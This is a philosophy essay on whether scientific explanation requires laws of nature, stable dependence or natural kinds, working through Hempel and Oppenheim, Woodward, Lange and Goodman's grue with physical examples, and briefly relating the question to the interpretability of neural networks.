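# What must be true of the world for explanation to work

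## What an explanation is and what it could require of the world

An explanation, in the sense that matters to science, says why something happened or why some regularity holds. The police explain a traffic accident by the ice on the road and the driver's drinking. Physicists explain the slow drift of Mercury's orbit by general relativity. Since the 1940s, philosophers have argued over what distinguishes explanations from accurate descriptions that explain nothing, such as a bird's entry in a field guide. That debate rests on another, about whether explaining anything presupposes that the world has a particular kind of structure and, if so, which kind.

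Four proposals about what explanation requires of the world come up repeatedly. Many philosophers have thought that it needs laws of nature, general truths that are not accidental and that support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Others add natural kinds, groupings such as gold or electrons that reflect real similarities among things and not only how people sort them. A more recent proposal is that most things must not depend on most other things. And some hold that the world must be compressible, so that a description much shorter than a full listing can capture it. The question now matters in practice to researchers trying to explain how large artificial neural networks behave, because these networks may lack the structure that explanation needs.

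### Explanandum and explanans

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the subject its vocabulary. The explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is what explains it. (Strictly, they applied both words to sentences. Later writers often use them for the facts as well.)

In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The drop and the rise are the explanandum. Two facts about this occasion belong to the explanans: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and the water is hot. The explanans also includes the general facts that glass and mercury both expand when heated, that mercury expands considerably more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The tube therefore warms and widens first, which gives the mercury more room and lowers its surface. Then the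 heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass and rises.

For a scientific example, when gas is heated in a sealed, rigid box, its pressure rises. One explanans is the ideal gas law, *PV = kT*, where *P* is pressure, *V* is volume, *T* is absolute temperature and *k* is a constant for a fixed amount of gas. The box keeps *V* the same, so pressure must rise in proportion to temperature. Warming the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin, for instance, raises the pressure by a tenth. A different explanans is the motion of the molecules. In a hotter gas they move faster on average, so they strike the walls harder and more often.

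Philosophers disagree about what makes either of these an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim defended the law-based account, on which explaining the rise in pressure means deducing it from at least one law and the particular conditions. Anyone who had known the law and the conditions could have predicted the rise.

In causal accounts, an explanation must identify what the outcome depended on, but it need not be a deduction. In James Woodward's version, a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different, such as what the pressure would have been in a box twice the size.

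Defenders of mechanistic accounts also want an explanation to describe the components that together produce an outcome and how those components are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the nerve impulse, which a mechanistic explanation accounts for by citing the cell membrane, its ion channels and the order in which the channels open and close.

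Philip Kitcher, the main defender of the unification account, held that explaining means deriving many facts with the same few patterns of argument. The molecular explanation does well by this standard, because much the same assumptions about molecules also let us derive how fast gases diffuse.

Finally, on pragmatic accounts an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the context in which someone asks the question determines which answers are relevant. An engineer who asks why the pressure in a boiler rose may want to hear about a stuck valve rather than molecules. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) reports an objection from Wesley Salmon, a leading defender of causal accounts. Salmon objected that a purely pragmatic account has no room for objective relevance, the connection between explanans and explanandum that holds whatever the questioner wants.

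These accounts require different things of the world. If explaining something means deducing it from laws, there must be laws. If it means applying the same few patterns widely, those patterns must recur in the world. A philosopher who accepts only the pragmatic account may require hardly any structure.

### Existence, discovery and understanding

The claim that explanation requires some structure X can be read in at least three ways, partly because "explanation" has several meanings. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver 2014) distinguishes four uses of the word through the example of Jon, an imaginary neuroscience lecturer. In the first, Jon explains the nerve impulse to his class, which is an act that can leave them confused even if the lecture is accurate. In the second, his equations explain it, and they are a text. In the third, his mental model explains it, though this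 way of speaking is slightly strained. In the fourth, the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane explains it, and that flow is a state of the world. Craver quotes Salmon's remark that explanations of this last kind "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them."

So X might be a condition of existence, without which there is no explanation to find. It might be a condition of discovery, which inquirers need to find an explanation that exists. Or it might be a condition of understanding, which people need to grasp an explanation once they are given it.

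The heated gas shows that the conditions for an explanation to exist can differ from the conditions for discovering it. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, point out that the formula *PV = kT* contains no information about which quantity causes which. The experimental set-up supplies it. When the rigid box sits in a large bath of hot water, the bath fixes the temperature and the walls fix the volume. The pressure of the gas affects neither of them, so pressure must be the effect. If nobody could ever warm a gas without also letting a little more gas leak into the box, warming would still raise the pressure by the same molecular route, so an explanation would exist. But no experimenter could tell how much of the rise came from the warming and how much from the leak. Being able to change the temperature and nothing else, which is roughly what philosophers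 call an intervention, therefore looks like a condition of discovery.

Weinberger and colleagues would accept this argument only in part. They think that people developed causal concepts to exploit the fact that interventions are often possible. They doubt that there would be a definite answer about what causes what in a world where such facts failed everywhere. On their view, then, if a condition for discovering causal relations fails badly enough, those relations may not exist either.

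A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and a record of every collision among them would be far too long for anyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* argues that, for a gas that expands into a larger container, such a record would also leave out part of the explanation. Almost any other arrangement of the molecules with the same starting pressure, volume and temperature would have led to the same final pressure. That fact helps explain why the gas ended up as it did, and a list of the collisions that occurred does not contain it. The same holds for the heated box. Even a being with unlimited memory who followed the whole record would lack part of the explanation, so the record is not a clear example of an explanation that exists but that nobody can grasp.

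Suppose someone makes a list of 1,000 random digits by throwing a ten-sided die, and the 412th digit is a 7. The angle of the throw and the bounce off the table presumably explain why, but nobody recorded the throw, so nobody will find that explanation. If someone had filmed all the throws closely enough, people could find and follow an explanation for each digit. But they could understand why the whole list runs as it does only by working through a thousand unconnected explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a strong version of this point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, claiming that observations with no regularities to exploit cannot be compressed and are therefore incomprehensible.

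Suppose the die is replaced with a radioactive source, and the timing of the decays sets the digits. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines that the 412th digit is a 7 rather than a 2. That digit then has no explanation, unless one counts "it had a one-in-ten chance" as an explanation, as some philosophers do.

All of this changes with the fact being explained. There is a short explanation for why the same table contains roughly a hundred 7s. Each digit had a one-in-ten chance of being a 7, whatever the other digits were, and in about 97 such tables out of 100 the count falls between 80 and 120. That explanation exists for both the die and the radioactive source, a statistician can find it, and a schoolchild can understand it. We therefore need to specify which fact about the table needs explaining before we can sensibly ask whether the explanation requires compressibility.

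Not everyone will accept the distinction between what an explanation needs to exist and what people need to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* considers an enormously complicated description of the particles in a table. One may say that this description explains the table's existence but people are too limited to benefit, or that something no person could follow is not an explanation. Philosophers with pragmatic leanings will prefer the second view, so for them some conditions for understanding an explanation are also conditions for it to exist. The two sides can still agree on what the particles do and on what people can follow, and those are the facts that matter when someone claims that explanation requires X.

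### From successful explanation to the structure of the world

Explanation can require something of the world as a whole or only of the particular system under study. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, describe a world-wide failure that physicists call superdeterminism. In a superdeterministic world, whenever a researcher believed she was changing one thing to see its effect on another, a hidden common cause would have produced both the change and the result, so experiments would mislead everywhere. The actual world does not seem to be like that, but some systems in it may still not be open to causal explanation. In general relativity, for instance, describing how matter is distributed already requires some facts about the geometry of spacetime, so it is unclear what it would mean to alter the matter alone and see how the geometry responds. Weinberger,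 Williams and Woodward conclude that researchers have to check case by case whether a system meets the preconditions for causal analysis. It is not enough that the system obeys laws, because much also depends on its initial conditions.

How could anyone establish that the world, or some part of it, has the required structure? The usual argument runs from success:

1. People successfully explain facts of a certain kind.
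2. They could not do so unless the world had X.
3. So the world has X, at least where they succeed.

Scientists often reason this way. Weinberger and colleagues cite polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait or disease by adding up tiny contributions from many places in the genome. The method presupposes that the trait arises from many small, roughly additive genetic influences. Because the scores predict well and the results replicate, geneticists infer that the presupposition holds for those traits. It also explains why earlier searches for single genes with large effects failed.

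The argument fails if the success is an illusion. Psychologists believed for years that they had shown various priming effects, in which a slight cue shifts a person's later behaviour. Much of that work did not replicate, so nobody should infer anything about the structure of the mind from its supposed explanations. The argument also fails if the success is real but did not depend on X. Nineteenth-century physicists predicted the behaviour of light very well with theories in which a mechanical ether carried it, but there is no ether, so their success cannot have required one.

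Weinberger and colleagues think their own use of the argument avoids this last problem because they know of no serious rival account of why causal methods work and, more importantly, can often check for the structure directly. A statistician, for example, can see that two variables are uncorrelated. This reply works well for independence but is much harder to give for some other candidates. Nobody can observe that a law makes things happen rather than merely summarising what happens, or that a useful category also marks a real division in nature. In those cases we have to rely almost entirely on the argument from success, and the example of the ether is a reason to be cautious about how much that argument can establish. And if X is needed only for discovering explanations, the success of science shows that the world has X but leaves open whether explanations could exist without it.

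### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The input, such as a sentence or picture converted to numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple further operation (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes on the result. Large networks have billions of weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with every input. In training, engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this a vast number of times. No one writes down a method for the task, so, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, the people who build a network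 typically do not know how it performs the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network's internal activity represents and uses, and for circuits, which are parts of the network that they claim carry out particular computations.

These researchers have access that physicists lack. They know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any number inside the network and run it again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that so much knowledge yields so little understanding, but the heated gas makes it less surprising. A full printout of the calculation for one input, like a record of molecular collisions, shows that this output resulted. It doesn't show which aspects of the input mattered, how far the weights could have differed without changing the behaviour, or how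 the network will treat a new sort of input. For the gas, a few large-scale quantities provide this kind of information, and people had thermometers and pressure gauges long before they could say anything exact about molecules. For networks, researchers have all the small-scale facts but must still work out which larger quantities to measure, if any do for a network what temperature and pressure do for a gas. Features are the leading proposal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. Someone who takes explanations to be states of the world might answer that the weights and activations already *are* the explanation, and that only human understanding is lacking. That could be true of some networks, but it would mean that their behaviour has no larger-scale pattern to find, and that claim needs its own evidence.

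## Whether explanation needs laws or only stable dependence

The law-based account makes the plainest demand on the world, since Hempel and Oppenheim required a law in every explanation. Philosophers call their account the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek for law. Written out as a deduction, with a starting pressure of 100 kilopascals, the explanation of the heated gas runs:

- Condition: the box holds a fixed amount of gas at a fixed volume.
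- Condition: the gas starts at 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals, and someone warms it to 330 kelvin.
- Law: for a fixed amount of gas, *PV = kT*.
- Conclusion: the pressure rises by a tenth, to 110 kilopascals.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for such an argument to be an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs. They must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Such arguments can also explain laws, as when physicists derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. On this view, an explanation and a prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the conclusion is already known. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed" therefore counts as incomplete, since nobody could have predicted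 the accident from that alone.

The general premise is required to be a law because a generalization that is true by accident can entail a fact without explaining it. Suppose that every coin in a man's pocket is silver. It follows that any particular coin in his pocket is silver, but this doesn't explain why that coin is silver. The coin is silver because a mint struck it from silver, and it would have been silver in anybody's pocket. A copper coin dropped into this pocket would stay copper. The gas law, by contrast, also holds for warmings that never took place. If someone had warmed the gas to 360 kelvin, the pressure would have risen to 120 kilopascals.

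Hempel and Oppenheim's own example of an accidental generalization was a sentence about a basket that happens to contain only red apples. They wanted to say why such sentences are not laws without appealing to what would have happened in other circumstances. Covering a finite number of things does not seem to disqualify a sentence, since "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" presumably does so too, and they treated it as lawlike. Mentioning a particular object, such as the basket, does not account for every case either. Hans Reichenbach's example, "All solid gold cubes are smaller than a cubic mile", mentions no particular thing, place or time, and it still looks like an accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later considered several more proposals, rejected them all and called the problem "highly recalcitrant".

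The coins show that some true generalisations cannot explain their instances. Only laws could explain if every other true generalisation were an accident like the coins, but much of what people cite in explanations seems to be neither a law nor an accident. The gas law is a doubtful case. At around 400 atmospheres, the pressure of nitrogen at room temperature is about a quarter higher than *PV = kT* gives. The law is therefore false as an exceptionless statement about gases, and the explanation above breaks the fourth condition. A defender could substitute a more exact equation, and then another, in the hope of reaching a true one. Or he could restrict the formula to moderate pressures, which means explaining the event by a relationship that holds over a limited range.

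Deduction from a law is also not enough for explanation. We can deduce the temperature of the heated gas from its pressure, although the pressure is the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard examples. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. One can also deduce that John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills, will not become pregnant from the generalisation that men who regularly take them do not become pregnant. In both cases, the facts offered as an explanation make no difference to the outcome. Someone who thinks that explanation needs laws can exclude these cases by also requiring the outcome to depend on those facts, but this raises the question of whether dependence would be enough without laws.

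### Explanations without a known law

According to *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, the model drew little published criticism for ten years, until Michael Scriven attacked it in 1958. His best-known counterexample came a few years later. A man knocks his knee against his desk, the inkwell tips over, and he explains the mess by citing the knock. He can't state a law that would let him deduce the spill. "Whenever a knee hits a desk, the inkwell on it tips over" is false. A true version would have to specify the force of the blow, the shape of the inkwell, how full it was, the friction of the desktop and much else, none of which he has measured. Yet he and anyone he tells know why the ink spilled.

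Scriven's example comes from daily life, but John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, argued in the 1990s that biology has no laws of its own either. He thought that some generalisations about living things belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, and that the distinctively biological ones describe outcomes of evolution, which could have been different. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for instance, each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering any given sperm or egg cell. That regularity depends on a mechanism of cell division that evolved and that natural selection could alter again. It also has exceptions. Some male house mice carry a stretch of chromosome that they pass to more than nine-tenths of their offspring. If a law can't depend on an evolutionary accident, Mendel's isn't a law, yet geneticists routinely use it to explain inheritance.

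Philosophers disagree about whether generalisations that describe stable dependence are laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some, including Woodward, deny that they are and conclude that explanation can do without laws. Others, such as Sandra Mitchell, use different criteria and count them as laws. Part of this dispute is about the word "law". If it covers any useful regularity that supports some claims about what would have happened, explanations probably do all involve laws, but Hempel and Oppenheim meant something stricter.

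Nancy Cartwright went further and doubted that even physics supplies exceptionless laws of wide scope. In her view, regular behaviour needs what she calls a nomological machine, an arrangement of parts stable and well shielded enough to produce the same result repeatedly. The Solar System is one, since the planets are far apart and so little disturbs them that their orbits are very regular. A banknote blowing around a city square isn't part of any such arrangement, and no physicist can say where it will land. Most physicists would answer that the laws of mechanics also hold for the banknote, and that the calculation is simply too hard. Cartwright regards this as an article of faith, because the evidence for the laws comes overwhelmingly from situations that are, or resemble, nomological machines. Her doubt is hard to refute, but engineers so often apply laboratory principles successfully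 in uncontrolled conditions that it is difficult to share fully.

### Laws that the explainer need not know

Hempel replied to Scriven that "caused" in "the knock caused the spill" is shorthand for a claim that some law connects events of these kinds. Without this claim, he argued, the man would only be saying that his knee hit the desk and then the ink spilled.

Donald Davidson gave this reply its most careful form in 1963, while arguing that people's reasons cause their actions. "A caused B" might mean that a law links A and B under the descriptions just given, which would require a law about knees and inkwells. Or it might mean only that some law links the two events under some descriptions, perhaps in terms of masses, velocities and forces unknown to the speaker. Davidson accepted the second reading. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which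 blows break which windows. If a hurricane causes a catastrophe, a precise law that covers the two events will probably not be stated in terms of hurricanes or catastrophes.

On this view, an explanation exists only if there is a law behind it, but people can discover or understand the explanation without knowing the law. This accounts for the inkwell example. It also accounts for Mendel's law, since physical laws may cover every individual cell division even if no biological law does. But it abandons much of the original model, because the explanans no longer has to contain a law and the explainer no longer has to have been able to predict the event.

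Moreover, the hidden law seems to contribute little to the explanation. Davidson imagined that one newspaper reports the hurricane on page 5 on Tuesday and another reports the catastrophe on page 13 on Wednesday. It is then true that the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13. This is a far worse explanation than "the hurricane caused the catastrophe", and the law cannot account for the difference because exactly the same law underlies both sentences. The difference is that the damage depended on the hurricane, but not on the page where it was reported. The town would have survived if the storm had died out at sea, but would have suffered just as much if the editor had put the story on page 6.

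It's also unclear why we should believe there is always such a law. Davidson thought a single case is often enough to persuade us that one exists. But in a single case we observe, at most, that the knock caused the spill. Inferring a law from this assumes that causation always involves laws, which is what Scriven's side doubts. If Cartwright is right, there may be no suitable law.

Bird (1999), in *Explanation and laws*, explores another way to keep the requirement. He keeps the idea that explaining a fact means showing how it falls under a law, but drops Hempel's hope of a template that any correct explanation must fit. On one view he examines, a law-based explanation at one level exists because of explanations at lower levels. This view describes the relation between chemistry and physics well. Like Davidson's reply, though, it gives at most a reason to think that laws underlie the explanations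 people actually give. A further argument would be needed to show that explanation is impossible without underlying laws.

### Woodward's alternative

Woodward starts from the dependence shown in the newspaper example. *Non-Causal Explanation in Science* (Pexton 2013) describes Woodward's account as extending the logic of experiments to causal explanation generally. The relationship we use to work out what would have happened if things had been different must be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of interventions and background changes, but it need not be a law.

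Suppose a steel spring is 10 centimetres long when slack and obeys Hooke's law, *F = −kx*. Here *x* is how far someone has stretched it, *F* is the force with which it pulls back (hence the minus sign), and *k* is its stiffness, 200 newtons per metre. If someone stretches it by 2 centimetres, or 0.02 metres, it pulls back with 200 × 0.02 = 4 newtons.

To find out whether the force depends on the stretch, an experimenter has to intervene on the stretch. She might fix one end of the spring and draw the other out with a screw. Turning the screw is an intervention if it affects the force only by changing the stretch and is not correlated with any other cause of the force. It would not be an intervention if her clamps were hot, because the heat would soften the steel and change the force by a second route. Nor would it be one if she used thick springs for the long stretches and thin ones for the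 short, because differences in stiffness would be mixed up with differences in stretch. Interventions don't have to involve people. A falling branch that catches on the spring and stretches it can also be an intervention, and Pexton stresses that Woodward's interventions include changes that nobody could bring about in practice.

The experimenter finds 6 newtons at 3 centimetres and 10 newtons at 5, which matches the formula. Suppose the metal begins to yield at 6 centimetres. At 9 centimetres the formula gives 18 newtons, but the spring pulls back with only 14, and it stays 2 centimetres longer after she lets go. So *F = −kx* with *k* at 200 is neither universal nor exceptionless. It applies to one spring, it fails beyond 6 centimetres, and once the spring has been overstretched, it may be wrong even at 3 centimetres.

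Even so, the relationship explains why the spring pulled with 4 newtons when she had stretched it by 2 centimetres. It tells us what the force depended on, and it correctly gives the force for every other stretch up to the limit:

| Stretch | Force from *F = −kx* | Force measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 4 N | 4 N |
| 3 cm | 6 N | 6 N |
| 5 cm | 10 N | 10 N |
| 9 cm | 18 N | 14 N |

The generalisation about the coins in the pocket has no such range. Moving a copper coin into the pocket is an intervention on the coin's location, and it makes the generalisation false. Woodward can therefore say why accidental generalisations don't explain without first defining a law. His account also handles the flagpole, because shortening the pole shortens its shadow, but interfering with the shadow doesn't shorten the pole.

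Some relationships explain more than others, because invariance comes in degrees. Engineers calculate *k* for an ordinary coil spring from the stiffness of the metal, the thickness of the wire, the width of the coil and the number of turns. With their formula we can also work out what would have happened with a different spring. If the wire had been twice as thick and the coil the same width, the spring would have been sixteen times as stiff, and the pull at 2 centimetres would have been 64 newtons. The formula gives a deeper explanation of the 4 newtons, but the simpler explanation was still an explanation before anybody had the formula.

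Scriven's inkwell example easily fits the view that explanation needs only stable dependence. The man whose knee caused the spill knows that the ink would not have spilled without the knock, and that a much lighter knock might not have spilled it. Similarly, a breeder can use Mendel's law to say that crossing two pea plants, each with one dominant and one recessive copy of a gene, will give the dominant trait in about three-quarters of the offspring. If one parent had carried two recessive copies, the proportion would have been half. These answers are right for a very wide range of crosses, even if evolution could have made inheritance work differently.

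Hempel would have disliked the definition of an intervention because it already uses the notion of a cause. He and other empiricists wanted to explain causation in terms of something more readily observable. Woodward doesn't try to do this, and Pexton calls the resulting circularity virtuous. Woodward's theory of explanation therefore doesn't also explain what causation is. But the circularity doesn't affect the narrower question of whether explanation needs laws, because we can know how the screw affects the spring without knowing a law.

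### Lange on why laws explain

Lange, in *Why do the Laws Explain Why?*, thinks that Woodward's account, as developed with Christopher Hitchcock, requires too little. He begins with a puzzle about how a law that could have been different can make anything necessary. Coulomb's law says that the force between two charged bodies at rest is proportional to the product of their charges divided by the square of the distance between them. The law seems to explain why every such pair, everywhere, has obeyed this formula, because it means they had to. But if the law itself merely happens to hold, it's hard to see how it could make anything else necessary. Many things also follow from the fact that George Washington was the first president of the United States, and they are not necessary in any interesting sense.

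Lange's solution is to find something special about the laws as a group. Write *q* □→ *p* for "if *q* had been the case, *p* would still have been the case". Take a set of truths that includes everything that follows logically from its members. He calls the set stable if, for every member *p* and all suppositions *q*, *r*, *s* and so on that are each consistent with the whole set,

*q* □→ *p*, *r* □→ (*q* □→ *p*), *s* □→ (*r* □→ (*q* □→ *p*)), and so on

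are true in every context. The laws of nature seem to form such a set. If Uranus's axis had pointed in another direction, the laws would have been the same, and they would also have been the same if, in addition, Uranus had been twice as heavy. The set built from the sentence about gold cubes is unstable, because it's consistent with that sentence that a very rich person should have wanted an enormous gold cube, and then there might have been one.

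Lange's other example is a rule that gives a particular car's acceleration on a dry, flat road for each position of the accelerator pedal. The rule would have failed if the car had had a different engine, so the set containing it is unstable. We could add a description of the engine to the set, but a different factory might have built a different engine, so we would have to add the factory too. Lange argues that the only stable set containing the pedal rule is the set of all truths, which is trivially stable because no counterfactual supposition is consistent with it. He can therefore define a law as a member of some stable set other than the set of all truths.

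Stable sets are also nested, meaning that one of any two contains the other. Suppose that two stable sets each had a member that the other lacked, *t* in the first and *s* in the second. Now suppose that at least one of *s* and *t* had been false. This is consistent with the first set, which doesn't contain *s*, so *t* would still have been true and *s* would have been false. By the same reasoning, the second set implies that *s* would still have been true, which is a contradiction. This nesting allows for grades of necessity. For example, the laws of motion might still have held if the laws about particular forces had been different, which would make the laws of motion necessary in a stronger sense.

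On Lange's account, a law explains because it would still have held whatever else had been the case, provided that was consistent with the laws. Lange takes these facts about what would have happened to be fundamental, and he says they make the laws laws. When asked what makes *q* □→ *p* necessary, he points to *r* □→ (*q* □→ *p*), then to the next level, and so on forever. But if each fact gets its necessity from the next, an endless series of them might still not explain why any of them is necessary. Lange replies that each one is unconditionally necessary, because nothing outside the series has to support it.

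Woodward and Lange both explain by appeal to what would have happened, but they disagree about how stable the dependence must be. Woodward requires it to hold only under some range of changes. Lange gives three main reasons to require more.

Lange first invents a rigged version of Coulomb's law, which gives a very different force for one exact combination of charges and distance that no two bodies ever happen to have. The rigged version is true, since nothing ever violates it, and it answers nearly all the same questions correctly. Lange thinks it explains nothing, at least in fundamental physics. Woodward could reply that Coulomb's law still does better because it answers one more question correctly, but this seems to miss what is wrong with the rigged law. The spring suggests a better answer, because Hooke's law breaks down where the metal yields, while the rigged law breaks down where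 nothing physical changes. The rigged law gives correct answers elsewhere only because it copies Coulomb's law there. Woodward should therefore require that the range over which a relationship holds not be arbitrary. He should also say something about which variables the relationship may use, since a suitably contrived quantity could hide the exception.

Lange's second case is the pedal rule, which holds only because the car happens to have a certain engine. He concludes that the rule is too much of a fluke to explain the car's acceleration, and that the engine ought to be in the explanation. This is persuasive if we want to know why cars of this kind accelerate as they do, but much less so if we want to know why the car accelerated more sharply at the second set of traffic lights than at the first. The engine was the same both times, but the driver pressed harder the second time. By Lange's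 own argument, no set of truths short of all of them makes the pedal rule stable. If only stable generalisations could explain, the rule couldn't help explain the difference, and we would need the laws of physics and a description of the engine to explain something every driver understands.

Lange grants that a generalisation can explain without being a law of physics, provided that it belongs to a set that is stable for the purposes of a particular field. He could treat a mechanic's purposes the same way. That would bring him much closer to Woodward, though he would still insist that the field's interests must determine which changes matter.

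Katrina Elliott and Lange later asked whether Woodward's principles for inferring the direction of causation are necessary truths. In *Responses*, Woodward (2022) rejected the demand for a deeper metaphysical basis. He answered that if a principle is true, or usually true, of systems in our world, we may use it for those systems, and that its truth also explains why it's useful. A similar answer is available for the accelerator pedal, though he was not discussing that example. The engine could have been different, but since it wasn't, we can rely on the rule.

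Lange's remaining reason is the hardest to answer. He holds that every pair of charged bodies has obeyed Coulomb's formula because the formula is a law. For Woodward, explaining a regularity means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. Newton's law of gravity explains in this way why bodies near the ground accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, because we can use it to calculate what the acceleration would have been if the Earth had twice the mass. But "it is a law that charges obey Coulomb's formula" contains no further quantity that we could imagine changing. If Coulomb's law is fundamental, Woodward's account offers no explanation of the regularity. Lange expects Woodward and Hitchcock to be untroubled by this and to regard "because it's a law" as an oversimplified explanation.

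### The weaker requirement

The case for requiring laws is weak for explanations of particular events. Lange himself describes a world where matches light when someone strikes them, but not when they are wet. Whatever conditions one adds to this rule, it still has exceptions. No set of contingent truths about this world is stable except the set of all of them, so by his definition it has no laws. Yet he allows that a given match there would have lit if someone had struck it. If someone strikes a dry match in that world and it lights, the striking seems to explain the flame as well as it does in ours. Lange acknowledges that some philosophers think there can be facts about what would have happened only if there are laws to support them. They will say that the world he describes is impossible, but they need an argument for their view, and the success of ordinary explanations doesn't provide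 one.

What the world has to provide, then, is dependence that is stable to some degree. The outcome must depend on something else in a way that would have persisted through a range of changes, and the range must include the cases with which we are comparing the actual one. To explain why the car accelerated harder the second time, the pedal rule has to hold for both positions of the pedal. It doesn't have to hold for other engines. (Why it is possible to change one thing at a time at all is a separate matter.)

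Woodward's talk of interventions makes this requirement a little too narrow, because some explanations depend on things that nothing could change. In Pexton's example, an animal's metabolic rate, the rate at which it uses energy, rises roughly as its body mass to the power of three-quarters, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses energy only about 1,000 times as fast. One well-known explanation, which biologists still dispute, derives the exponent from the geometry of branching networks, such as blood vessels, that fill a three-dimensional body. In two dimensions, the exponent would be two-thirds. Nobody can change the number of dimensions of space, so Pexton suggests changing it in a model. If such explanations are good, the dependence doesn't have to be causal, but it still has to hold across a range of cases, including some that exist only in the model.

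The case for laws is strongest when what we want to explain is itself universal. A relationship that holds over a limited range can explain why one spring pulled with 4 newtons, but not why every pair of charges in the history of the universe has obeyed the same formula. Either there is a law in something like Lange's sense, or we must accept the regularity without an explanation. Whether that would be a loss depends partly on whether laws make things happen or only summarise what happens.

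## Whether explanation needs natural kinds

A contrived vocabulary could hide the exception in Lange's rigged version of Coulomb's law. So anyone who thinks explanation needs laws, or only stable dependence, has to say which terms may be used to state the law or dependence. A common answer is that the terms must pick out natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect real similarities.

### Grue emeralds

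In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example of a bad term, *grue*. With a cutoff date of 2050, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the same stones are evidence for both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". Yet the two generalisations conflict over an emerald first dug up in 2051, which would have to be blue to be grue. Everyone expects it to be green. Philosophers call a predicate projectible if its observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones. Goodman's puzzle is why "green" should be projectible when "grue" is not.

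Goodman was writing mainly about prediction, but the trouble carries over to explanation. Suppose a museum visitor asks why a particular emerald is green, and somebody answers with this deduction:

- Condition: the stone is an emerald.
- Condition: a gemmologist examined it in 2020.
- General premise: all emeralds are grue.
- Conclusion: the stone is green.

The conclusion follows, the deduction needs the general premise, and people can test that premise by looking at emeralds. The explanation is still terrible, because the gemmologist's visit had nothing to do with the colour. Hempel and Oppenheim required true premises, so they could reply that the general premise is false if emeralds stay green after 2050. But we can easily contrive a predicate that avoids this objection. Call a stone *grue by weight* if it is green and weighs less than a billion tonnes, or is blue and weighs at least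 that much. Presumably no emerald weighs a billion tonnes, so all emeralds are grue by weight. A deduction of the same form then "explains" the stone's colour partly by its weighing only five grams.

These deductions lack a law, but the form of their general premises doesn't show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* makes the same point with copper. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are, even though the two inferences have the same form.

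Rudolf Carnap proposed excluding predicates whose definitions mention a particular time or place, as the definition of "grue" mentions 2050. (His rule would not exclude "grue by weight".) Goodman answered that whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts with. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

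### Similarity as a fact about the world

Most people respond to this by saying that green things really are alike and grue things are not. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, took roughly this line. He held that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind, and that things of a kind are similar to one another. He was uneasy about the notions of kind and similarity because neither has a precise definition of its own. He thought that people are born with a sense of which things resemble which, and that natural selection probably shaped it, because a sense of similarity that fits the regularities of nature leads to better expectations.

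Our inborn sense of similarity relies heavily on colour, which matters very little in physics. So Quine expected each science to develop its own, more exact standard of similarity, as Khalidi (2013) recounts in *Naturalizing Kinds*. Chemists would compare substances by their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by ancestry or genes. In a mature science, nobody would need the general notion of similarity.

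The evolutionary explanation cannot settle the matter alone. It shows why our sense of similarity suited our ancestors' world, but animals that sorted things by grue would have done exactly as well so far, because 2050 has not yet arrived.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, located the difference more directly in the world. If every class of things counts as a property, then any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, however alike or unlike they are. Sharing a property in this sense therefore can't be what makes things alike. Lewis concluded that we also need to recognise a small minority of natural properties, which make the things that share them resemble each other and matter to what those things can cause. Grue is not one of them. He left open what makes a property natural. It might be a universal (a single entity present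 in each thing that has the property), or it might simply be a basic fact that some classes are natural.

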